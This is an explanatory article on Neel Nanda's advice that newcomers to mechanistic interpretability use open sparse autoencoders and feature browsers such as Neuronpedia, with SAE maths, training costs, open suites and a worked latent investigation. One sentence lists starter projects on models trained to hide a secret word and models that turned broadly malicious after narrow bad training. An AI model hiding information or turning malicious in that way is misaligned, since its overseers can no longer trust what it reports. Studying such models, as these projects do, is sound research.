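# Neel Nanda's advice to start interpretability with existing feature browsers and open sparse autoencoders

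## What Nanda advises, where the advice came from and who has taken it up

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network works by examining its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has written guides for newcomers to the field since 2022. He repeatedly advises them to learn by looking inside models with tools that other people have built. In 2022 he recommended Neuroscope, a website that shows which texts most activate each neuron in several small language models. By 2025 he was recommending open sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activations in a more readable form and that anyone can download. He asks beginners to write code that uses an SAE but tells them they don't need to learn to train one.

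### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers compute on one token at a time. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies its own output vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation is high.

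A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". Some neurons correspond closely to a single feature. Nanda (2024), in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, points to a study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues that found neurons for particular languages, such as French. The same researchers found evidence that models detect compounds like "social security" with many neurons at once, each of which also responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model seems to represent far more features than a layer has dimensions, so it uses a particular combination of many neurons, called a direction, for each feature, and these directions overlap. The interference is tolerable because only a few features are present on any one token, but the activation of a single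 neuron can reflect several different features.

The simplest way to guess what a neuron does is to run the model over a large body of text, keep the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly, and look for something they share. These passages are called the neuron's max activating dataset examples. A consistent pattern is fairly good evidence that the neuron responds to that feature, but much weaker evidence that it responds to nothing else.

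An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. Take an activation x, a list of d numbers such as the residual stream at one token. The SAE encodes x as a much longer list f of m numbers, then decodes f into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the two matrices W and the two vectors b, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f is a latent. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activations, so the second equation rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises the SAE for having many latents active at once. An SAE's width is m, its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents above zero on a token. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Nanda's team suggests a width of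 about 262,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60 to most people who want to find features in Google's Gemma 3 models. With those settings, more than 99.9% of the latents are at zero on a typical token.

This training does not explicitly reward latents that a person can understand. The hope is that sparsity will produce them anyway, and Nanda judged in 2024 that this seems to work in practice. He has since come to prefer "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the concept, because the two may not match. A latent has max activating examples just as a neuron does, so a website called a feature browser can give each latent its own page, as can be done for neurons, often with a label written by a language model. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction that Nanda co-wrote, starts with these basics and moves on to building a map of a model's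 features and to steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change its output.

### From Neuroscope to the 2025 guide

Nanda built Neuroscope to accompany a long list of research problems that he thought newcomers could work on. Every neuron in the models it covers has a page showing the 20 texts that most activate it. The models include GPT-2 and a series that Nanda trained himself, some with only one or two layers and none much bigger than GPT-2 Medium. Many of the neurons are odd. For example, a visitor can find out in a minute, without writing code, that neuron 456 in a one-layer model fires on the word "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs.

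The list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this an exercise. Its chapter on learned features has about sixty problems. The first, which Nanda gave his easiest rating, is to explore random neurons, guess what one responds to, and test the guess in an interactive version of the tool by typing in new text and watching the neuron respond. In the problems that follow, the reader looks for a particular kind of neuron, such as one that marks a whole stretch of text as base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), one that joins the pieces of a split word, or one whose obvious first explanation turns out to be wrong.

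Nanda also described a more deliberate approach, in which people predict what features a model should have and then look for them. This can find features that no single neuron represents, but he preferred browsing first because people who start from predictions will mostly find what they predicted. He called max activating examples useful but somewhat unreliable, and he did not expect these projects to reverse-engineer anything rigorously. He thought they would give people a feel for what is inside a model and a starting point for harder work, and that newcomers might enjoy them.

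In 2023 Nanda turned the exercise into a weekend project in *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. He offered Neuroscope, the least demanding project in the guide, to anyone who wanted to do little coding. Participants would read the top texts for various neurons, guess the feature, then try out inputs interactively. He wrote that they did not really need to understand how transformers work or how to use TransformerLens, his code library for reading and editing a model's internals. But he also suggested inventing a small algorithmic task, training a toy model on it and working out what the model had learned, which he thought was the most likely way to get a satisfying answer in a weekend. The guide recommends reuse more loosely, in his remark that it is enough to play in a notebook with "a small-ish model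 that someone else trained".

SAEs do not appear in either of these texts, because researchers only began using them widely in late 2023. The 2024 reading list has a section on them, where Nanda called them one of the most promising tools in the field. He referred readers who wanted to understand the technique to a tutorial from ARENA, a course of coding exercises, because he thought explanations with code teach better than papers do. He did not yet distinguish using SAEs from training them. He recommended reading all of *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer model, partly for its tips on training SAEs well.

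Nanda's September 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, separates using sparse autoencoders from training them. It lists four techniques as "Essential": activation patching (copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes), linear probes (simple classifiers that detect a chosen property from activations), max activating dataset examples, and "Using Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)". Nanda adds that for SAEs "you only need to write code that uses an SAE, not trains one". He expects learners to be able to code each of the four techniques on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small, with as much help from a language model as they like, and to explain the core of it correctly.

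Further down, Nanda grades the chapters of the ARENA course. He rates the basics of interpretability "Essential" and a chapter on activation patching "Recommended". The lesson on SAEs gets the lower grade of "Worthwhile". He tells readers to "Skim or Skip section 1" of that lesson and to take from the rest an intuition for what SAEs are, their strengths and weaknesses, and "how to use an open source SAE". He adds, "Don't worry about training them".

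Before any of this, Nanda's guide has beginners learn linear algebra and the programming library PyTorch and code a simple transformer from scratch, all within a first stage of at most a month. This is stricter than the hackathon guide, whose readers could browse neurons without knowing what a transformer was. "Start with existing tools" is therefore a fair summary of how he wants beginners to do their first investigations, but not of what he wants them to study first.

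Nanda returns to feature browsers in the second stage, a few weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each. He suggests using the attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, the best-known such site, to form a hypothesis about the model Gemma 2B, then checking it by another method, such as changing the prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram that estimates which internal units contributed to a model's output on one prompt, and through which other units. This goes beyond browsing pages of latents, although the user still has to read what each unit in the graph stands for. He also lists SAEs among the skills for two other starter projects. In one, the learner tries to extract a secret word from models that a researcher has trained to hide it, and in the other, the learner explores models that became broadly malicious after training on a narrow bad task. He also suggests looking at an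 SAE or an attribution graph as a way to get unstuck. He lists choosing a compute-heavy project as a common mistake, and his example is training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that span several layers of a model.

By then his enthusiasm had cooled. Applications for his stream at MATS, a research mentoring programme, had closed a few days before the guide appeared. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda had told applicants that SAEs are useful but that it is easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do.

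### Nanda and Gemma Scope

People who repeat the advice may name a particular collection, usually Gemma Scope, the large set of open SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models in 2024. Nanda does not name it in his September 2025 guide; he writes of "an open source SAE" and leaves the choice to the reader. He did name a different collection early in 2025, in a list of project ideas for MATS applicants. He suggested testing how well Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, transfers to a reasoning model derived from that model, which is a research question rather than a first exercise.

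Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends Gemma Scope to beginners. The company describes *Gemma Scope* (2024), an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, as a beginner-friendly introduction to interpretability. It explores a single small model, Gemma 2 2B. In December 2025, the team released a successor for the Gemma 3 models, with a second demonstration focused on features and circuits relevant to safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) recommends that anyone new to interpretability start with the original demonstration.

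Nanda runs this team and co-wrote *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the six-author technical paper on the new release. He very likely agrees with the recommendation, but it was the team that made it. The claim "Nanda tells beginners to start with Gemma Scope" therefore combines his general advice with the team's specific recommendation.

Students who follow Nanda's guide to the ARENA lesson do, however, meet Gemma Scope there, whether or not he names it. In a footnote to the release announcement, Google DeepMind says that the ARENA material will switch to the new SAEs "in place of the models from the 2024 Gemma Scope release". This link through ARENA is poor evidence that the wider field has adopted Nanda's advice, because Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA tutorials, is also the first author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper.

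### Who has taken it up

Some learners say publicly that they are following the guide. *Neel Nanda's tutorial*, an anonymous page of study notes, says so in its first line and lists the four essential techniques as things to code, including "Using SAEs" and max activating examples. The learner has written a small transformer with the help of Nanda's template and has found one of the classic papers too complicated for now. The notes include a plan to use SAEs but no results from using one.

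*The Field at a Glance*, a student's blog post from April 2026, credits Nanda's writing as a main source, along with conversations with several professors at Yale. The student drew on Nanda's broader picture of the field and its traps, and the post does not show that the student began with a browser or an open SAE.

Two people thanked Nanda in the comments under the guide: a recent graduate who is moving into AI safety research alone, and a parent who is too busy to apply to his programme but means to keep learning. The graduate asked how long to spend choosing a field before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that trying a small project over a weekend teaches people more about whether the work suits them than a lot of reading and thinking does. Another commenter agreed that people without much machine learning experience should avoid compute-heavy work, since they will waste money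 and get through fewer experiments, but added that employers in industry value experience with large training runs. This evidence shows that people read the guide and that at least one has copied the advice about SAEs into a plan, but not how many readers act on it.

Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia, the site Nanda now recommends, in 2023 and seeded it partly with data from Neuroscope, a site Nanda had built. DeepDecipher, which Albert Garde, Esben Kran and Fazl Barez released the same year, also drew on Neuroscope and put its examples next to other descriptions of the same neurons. Both projects adopted Nanda's idea of a page for each neuron.

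Neuronpedia has since grown considerably. In a newsletter from early 2026, it offered search over more than 64 million latents from SAEs and transcoders (a variant that approximates an MLP layer) across ten Gemma 3 models, and it too told readers to try the original Gemma Scope demonstration first. Decode, the organisation behind the site, also maintains SAELens, a code library for training and using SAEs. By August 2026 Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. SAEs were by then one of several methods on the site, which also hosted probes and custom vectors and prominently featured newer techniques, including one that translates a model's activations into ordinary text.

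Most people who use these tools probably do so for reasons unrelated to Nanda's guides. McDougall and colleagues present Gemma Scope 2 as a response to a surge of research that uses SAEs to study how models behave and to trace circuits, the chains of internal steps behind an output. A researcher with a question about Gemma 3 has good reason to download an existing SAE for it, and may never have read any advice for beginners.

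## Whether to use an open SAE or train one

Nanda does not explain why beginners can skip training SAEs, but the rest of his 2025 guide suggests a reason. He thinks people learn research by trying things and seeing what happens, so he wants them to start with the skills that give the quickest feedback. A learner who has downloaded an SAE can run a prompt through it and see within seconds which latents fire. Training one usually takes hours, and a beginner may not be able to tell afterward whether it worked.

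### Fast and slow feedback

Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Feedback on writing and debugging an experiment, or interpreting a single result, comes within minutes or hours. Each attempt at exploring a problem without getting stuck takes days. It takes weeks to learn whether an experiment was a good choice, and months to learn whether a research idea was good. He tells beginners to practise the skills with fast feedback first and to work around the slow ones. For example, someone who can't yet recognise a good research problem can extend a published paper.

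Nanda also advises people who are exploring to aim for a new plot every few minutes, if their experiments are short enough. They should think of alternatives before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, and change their approach after two hours without learning anything. With an open SAE, a learner can keep up this pace by running a prompt, reading about the latents that fire, then changing a word and running it again. If the SAE needs six hours of training first, every change to the settings means another six hours of training, and a project of a few days allows only a handful of attempts. The learner can do other things during training, but can't return to the question about the model until it finishes.

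Nanda's warning against compute-heavy first projects fits the same reasoning. He also advises beginners against building on highly technical papers, and his example is *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which presents a method for tracing how SAE latents affect one another. Many open SAEs also already have pages on Neuronpedia, an advantage he does not mention. Someone who trains an SAE has to collect the top examples and write the labels before there is anything to browse.

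### What training involves

To train an SAE, a researcher picks one place in a model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, and runs the model over a large amount of text to collect the activations there. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, then shuffled and rescaled the activations. The typical size of activations varies greatly from layer to layer, so without rescaling, training settings that work on one layer may fail on another.

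The SAE then learns by minimising a loss, which for Gemma Scope was:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation x and the reconstruction x̂. The second term is the number of latents above zero multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. A higher λ produces fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this tradeoff for two Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. The SAE with 38 latents active on an average token misses about 23% of the variance in the activations, and the one with 76 active misses about 19%.

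The number of active latents changes in whole steps, so ordinary training, which relies on small gradual improvements, can't reduce it directly. Google DeepMind used an approximation and gave each latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent is zero. Other designs penalise the sum of the activations or keep only the k largest. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the manual page for the SAELens library, covers seven designs and already marks three as legacy.

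No one knows the right λ in advance, so researchers usually train several SAEs with different values and compare them. If the penalty rises too quickly, many latents can become dead, meaning they never fire. Researchers usually prevent this by raising the penalty gradually, which adds another setting to tune. Decode Research also finds that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, and does not know why. It suggests copying the settings of a published SAE.

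After training, the researcher checks the reconstruction error, the L0 and the number of dead latents. They can also put the reconstructed activations back into the language model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Latents that fire on a large share of tokens are also a problem because they tend to be harder to interpret. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind added a penalty that could eliminate all latents firing on more than 10% of tokens.

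A good score on these checks does not guarantee that the latents mean anything, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in both technical papers that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. This is especially a problem for beginners who train their own SAE, because a latent that makes no sense could be the result of a mistake in the training code, poor settings, or the model not having a tidy feature there. With a well-tested open SAE, they can spend most of their effort on the last possibility.

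### The cost of one SAE and the cost of a suite

Training a single SAE takes fairly little compute. According to Decode Research, people can typically train a decent one for a real language model in a matter of hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. The worked example in its manual is smaller: an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on a one-layer model using about 123 million tokens.

Some purposes may need even less data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were only slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions than those trained on 500 million. More data did not reliably make the latents easier to describe.

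But individual latents were much less stable. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with its nearest counterpart in the 500-million-token SAE. They counted a match only if the two closely agreed in both the direction that makes them fire and the direction they add to the reconstruction. For one common design, 2% of latents matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Some mismatch is expected, since SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also differ substantially. Still, an SAE trained on few tokens can pass the usual tests even though most of its latents would have come out differently with more data. This is a problem for making claims about a particular latent, but hardly matters for learning how SAEs work.

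Google DeepMind trained its SAEs for much longer, on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, training an SAE with about 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take roughly 24 hours, not counting the time to collect the activations. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, far more than a student is likely to have. SAELens avoids the storage problem by generating activations during training, but it has to run the language model again for every new attempt.

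Full suites are much larger. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It also covers three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, and there are more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different sparsity. To train them, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over a fifth as much compute as it took to train GPT-3.

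Gemma Scope 2 extends this to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has twelve SAEs, covering the same three places at two widths and two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model have a wider selection, with up to a million latents. These SAEs are available for both the base and chat models. The release also includes transcoders for every layer, cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma models, and models that take activations from four layers at once. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters.

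A student who wants one SAE for one layer would pay far less than this. Many beginners could afford to train a small one, so their main reason to use an open SAE is to save time and attention. Money becomes a serious consideration when a question involves many layers, as in tracing a circuit. Google DeepMind said it published Gemma Scope because the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs limited research outside industry.

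### When training makes sense

The most obvious reason to train an SAE is that nobody has published one for the model being studied, though this is less common than it used to be. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main open suites, including Llama Scope, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the suite that Qwen's developers released in May 2026.

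| Suite | Models | Where the SAEs read activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output (27B: residual stream only) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Residual stream only |

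In September 2025 Nanda was recommending Qwen3 as a good default family of models to study, but its developers didn't release a suite of SAEs until Qwen-Scope, eight months later. He also advised against mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, because their size makes them awkward to work with. Two of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are of that kind.

Open SAEs still don't cover every model. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs trained from scratch for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, mostly with a library's default settings. Qwen-Scope came out four months later and covers neither model. It also uses the base version of every model except one, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. A beginner who finds no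 SAE for a model can usually switch to one that has an SAE, unless the question is about the original model. If an SAE exists only for the base version, training it further on chat data may be enough to adapt it to the chat version, which is how Google DeepMind made the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

Anyone who downloads an SAE still has to prepare activations as its makers did. The Gemma and Llama suites leave out start, end and padding tokens. To use OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the user has to centre and rescale each activation first. The Qwen team filtered out unusually large activations but, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did not specify the exact threshold.

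A specialised subject is another reason to train. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and one trained on general web text uses most of them for common patterns, so it may miss what matters in medicine, for example. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* with SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the same design and widths as Gemma Scope, but only about 50 million tokens. Their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance in activations than Gemma Scope's at every level of sparsity. The researchers also found latents for specific clinical ideas, such as infectious mononucleosis.

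This is a large gain from a small amount of data, but some of it could come from fitting exam questions rather than from training on medicine in general. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples came from one collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put all their examples into a uniform format. The SAEs were also trained on about as much data as Ghosh and colleagues' 50-million-token SAEs, most of whose latents did not closely match those of the longer run. A narrow subject may need less data, though.

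A researcher studying a specialised subject can also keep the open SAE and add to it. A participant in the MATS mentoring programme compared three approaches on Gemma 2B, using collections of school and college textbooks with 1 to 10 million tokens each. The first was to continue training a general SAE on the textbooks, and the second was to train a small new SAE on them. The third was to leave the general SAE unchanged and train a small SAE on its errors, so that the new latents would represent only what the general SAE had missed.

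The first two approaches were slightly better at preserving the model's predictions. But continued training barely changed the latents, whose top examples and apparent meanings stayed the same. Training on the errors produced rarer and more novel latents. Two people who did not know which SAE each latent came from also rated these latents as more specific to the subject than the small new SAE's. The experiment covered only one model, but it suggests that an open SAE is useful even when it misses the features a researcher wants.

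Both reasons can apply at once. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on a medical corpus for three text-embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers for search. SAE suites made for chat models would have been no use to them. On medical data like the training corpus, their SAEs gave better search results than the original embeddings. On other medical collections, the SAEs lost less accuracy than their dense counterparts, in which most of the numbers are not zero. The researchers published the weights, so others with the same problem may not have to train their own SAEs.

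The remaining reason to train an SAE is to study SAEs themselves. Nanda is unenthusiastic about much of this work. In his guide he describes small improvements to SAE designs as the tail end of a fad, though he encourages substantially different methods and attempts to fix conceptual flaws. Open SAEs are also enough to study some questions about the method. Gemma Scope has SAEs of seven widths for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so anyone can study how a broad latent in a narrow SAE splits into finer ones in a wider SAE. Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs that differ only in their random starting point.

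### Engineering skills and Nanda's own tools

The commenter on Nanda's guide who agreed that novices should avoid compute-heavy work also pointed out that they might miss practical knowledge that employers in industry want. Large GPU clusters are hard to use, and someone who only downloads other people's SAEs will not get the experience that comes from, for example, fine-tuning a model across several GPUs.

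Nanda concedes much of this. He writes that his curriculum is often good enough for academic labs, but that most industry labs expect much stronger engineering. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his own team turns down otherwise promising researchers. He means navigating a large shared codebase and writing code that others can maintain, which he expects to take much longer to learn than the basics of interpretability. A beginner who trains one SAE on one GPU with a library's script gets little practice at either skill, or at running a cluster. People who want a job in industry need to get most of that experience elsewhere.

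Nanda may also have a personal interest in this advice, since he built Neuroscope and TransformerLens and his team made Gemma Scope. Near the start of the guide he apologises for linking so often to his own work, which he says is what he knows best. He does not add that his team publishes open SAEs, which learners who follow his advice are quite likely to use.

This seems a minor problem for the advice to use SAEs without training them, because the argument applies equally to other people's SAEs. Someone studying Qwen3 8B saves the same time with Qwen-Scope. Nanda also criticises his own research. The SAE work he calls a fad includes papers he co-wrote, and he no longer recommends the kind of toy-model project that helped make him known. His involvement could matter more to his decision to put SAEs on the essential list, since simpler methods often do as well on practical tasks. But the same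 list includes linear probes, which a learner can train in minutes without any SAE.

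## A first investigation, step by step

A good first project is to work out what one latent in an open SAE responds to. The learner reads the latent's page on Neuronpedia, makes a guess, and tries to prove the guess wrong, first by typing texts into the website and then by running many more texts in code. This should fit within the one to five days that Nanda allows for a practice project.

### Choosing a model and an SAE

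Gemma 2 2B is a sensible choice for the whole project. Google DeepMind recommends a demonstration to newcomers that uses this model, and most of the sample code in SAELens' *Usage Guide* uses one of its SAEs, so a beginner can start from a working example. That SAE reads the residual stream at layer 12 and has about 16,000 latents. Gemma 3 needs a newer part of the library that is still in beta.

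The main reason to choose Gemma 3 is that Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for its chat versions, which suit questions about how an assistant behaves. Google DeepMind usually recommends SAEs with a width of about 262,000 and a medium L0. It also recommends residual stream SAEs from the four layers of each model that have the widest selection, unless the project traces circuits.

Wider SAEs tend to have more specific latents, which are often easier to name but may miss more relevant texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents fire on new texts that closely resemble their known examples. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents fired on an average of 92 to 94% of these texts at a width of about 65,000 and 85 to 87% at a width of a million. The small SAE is fine for learning the method.

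Before choosing a model, it helps to check that the website can run new text through it. Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* page, for example, lists live testing as not enabled. The sample code on Google DeepMind's download page for the 4B chat model will probably give an error, because it requests layer 12 from a folder that should contain only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

Attribution graphs need transcoders instead of SAEs. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, again as a sum of a few learned directions, so its latents describe what the layer computes. If the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers are linear, which makes it much easier to work out how much each one contributed. Some of Gemma Scope 2's transcoders also have a skip connection:

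ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

Here x is the layer's input, ŷ is the predicted output and f is the list of latents. The last term models the linear part of the layer's computation, and the latents model the rest. Google DeepMind found this version strictly better and recommends it, with a width of 16,000 if compute is limited.

### Reading the page

Neuronpedia offers several ways to find a latent. The random button fits Nanda's preference for being surprised, though it can take a few tries to find something interesting. Searching the labels is quick but depends on the labels being right. Neuronpedia can also run a user's own text through a model and list the latents that fire most. This is probably the best option for someone who already has a question about the model, because it doesn't rely on labels.

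According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a latent's page shows its top examples, a box for testing new text, and usually a machine-written label, sometimes with a score out of 100. It also lists the latent's positive and negative logits. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token, and these lists show which tokens the latent makes more or less likely. For example, latent 1495 in one layer 29 SAE for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B promotes many forms of ellipsis and suppresses "dude" and strings of exclamation marks. A first guess might be that it relates to trailing off.

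The same page gives a density of 0.901%, the share of tokens on which the latent fires. Neuronpedia lists the page's data as 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens, so the latent would fire about 1.1 million times. A page can show only a tiny fraction of these, so learners should read weaker examples as well as the strongest, and collect more of them in code if the page has too few. Tian and colleagues used ten top examples for each latent and five more drawn from the rest, with stronger activations more likely to be picked.

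The choice of dataset matters too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in BERT, an older Google language model, that seem to encode one simple concept but encode something far more complex. For one neuron, the top examples from a set of trivia questions were about song lyrics, those from Wikipedia were about historical events, and those from a collection of books were about taking objects out of containers. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and misunderstood the neuron.

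The paper attributes this partly to how BERT arranges its activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any common dataset. Nanda thinks several features can activate the same neuron by different amounts, and the top examples show only the strongest feature in the dataset. He thinks using the kind of text the model was trained on helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures, but they may not always succeed. The page for latent 1495 uses only chat data, so it is worth testing the latent on other text, such as news articles or novels, before deciding what it does.

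It is best to write down a guess before reading the label. A language model writes the label from some of the same top examples, so it can make the same mistakes as a person. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one latent had a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it at all. The latent responded to the programming language Dart. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but its latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to show the advantages of its own labelling method, so these labels are probably worse than average.

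Other evidence also suggests that bad labels are common enough to worry about. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes a manual check of 100 outputs that an automatic judge had scored as zero against the existing labels. Poor labels caused 43.5% of these failures, while only 27% were clear mistakes by the model under test. The check covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many labels are bad overall.

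### Trying to prove the guess wrong

Nanda gives two examples of how guesses go wrong. Someone may think a neuron responds to cutlery when it only responds to forks. Or they may think it responds to romance novels when it responds to all fiction, because the dataset contains mostly romance. Reading more of the top examples won't help, because they fit both the right guess and the wrong one. The learner needs texts that fit one guess but not the other, such as a sentence about spoons or a page from a detective novel.

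Neuronpedia lets users test latents on new text because the top examples can be misleading. Its demonstration uses a latent in GPT-2 Small that seems to be about Star Wars, and the latent fires on a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. But a latent for science fiction in general would also have fired on that sentence. A sentence about Star Trek would help tell the two apart. Learners should include plenty of texts that they expect not to activate the latent, because people naturally think of examples that fit their guess.

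Rewording or translating a text is another good test. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses this test to check Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope 2. A latent that responds to a topic should fire however the text is written. If it stops firing when the text is in Russian, it may respond to particular English words instead.

The learner can then delete words, swap in synonyms or cut the text from the beginning to see how much of it the latent depends on. These edits have to account for tokens as well as words. In one of Nanda's examples, a neuron fires on the last token of "Eiffel Tower", which is split into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Deleting either word stops the neuron from firing, so it looks like an Eiffel Tower neuron, but its activation might not depend on "el" at all. Small edits can also change how text splits into tokens. For example, a name may be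 one token after a space and two without one. Printing the tokens after each edit avoids confusion.

Another common mistake is to explain an activation by the words that come after it. GPT-2 and Gemma compute the activations for each token from that token and the ones before it, so later text can't be the cause. It can still be a clue, because a latent may fire when the model is about to predict a certain word.

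### Running the same latent in code

A few dozen typed sentences can be enough to disprove a guess about a latent, but they are too few to measure how often the guess is right. To measure that, the learner loads the model and the SAE with SAELens, runs more texts through the model, passes the layer 12 activations to the SAE's `encode` function and reads the chosen latent's activation. SAELens has a notebook tutorial on loading and analysing an existing SAE. Its SAEs also work with activations from other libraries, such as Hugging Face Transformers, which is useful for models that TransformerLens doesn't support. For Gemma 2, TransformerLens is more convenient because SAELens can attach an SAE directly to the model, which makes it easy to edit latents later.

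The learner first reproduces the website's activations on a few of its own examples. If they don't match, the learner may have loaded the model incorrectly. By default, TransformerLens processes models in a way that changes their activations, but most SAEs were trained on raw ones, so SAELens recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`. Missing context can also cause a mismatch. When Tian and colleagues cut each example down to the ten tokens on either side of the activating one, many latents no longer fired. The learner should ignore activations on the special token at the start of a text, because Gemma Scope's training data left it out.

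### Measuring precision and recall

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores a latent as a yes-or-no detector for a feature, counting any activation above zero as a yes. Precision is the share of tokens the latent fires on that have the feature. Recall is the share of tokens with the feature that the latent fires on. The benchmark uses synthetic data, so it is known which tokens have the feature, but anyone studying a real model has to supply those labels.

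Suppose a latent's top 20 texts are all about beekeeping, so the learner guesses that it is a beekeeping latent. They run it on a million tokens, of which 4,000 are about beekeeping. The latent fires on 10,000 tokens, and 3,000 of these are about beekeeping.

precision = 3,000 / 10,000 = 30%

recall = 3,000 / 4,000 = 75%

So the latent fires on most of the beekeeping tokens, but 70% of its activations are on something else. You can't see this on the page because it sorts examples by activation strength, and the top 20 are only 0.2% of the 10,000 activations. In a random sample of 20 activations, only about six would be about beekeeping. The page also can't show the 1,000 beekeeping tokens on which the latent didn't fire, since it only shows texts that activate the latent.

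The guess may still be right about strong activations. Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 strongest are about beekeeping:

| What counts as firing | Tokens | About beekeeping | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 75% |
| The 2,000 strongest activations | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | 47.5% |

The learner should report both rows and then read some of the 7,000 activations that don't fit the guess. If many of them are about ants and wasps, the guess was too narrow, and "social insects" might be a better description. If they show no pattern, the latent may reliably detect the guessed concept only when it fires strongly.

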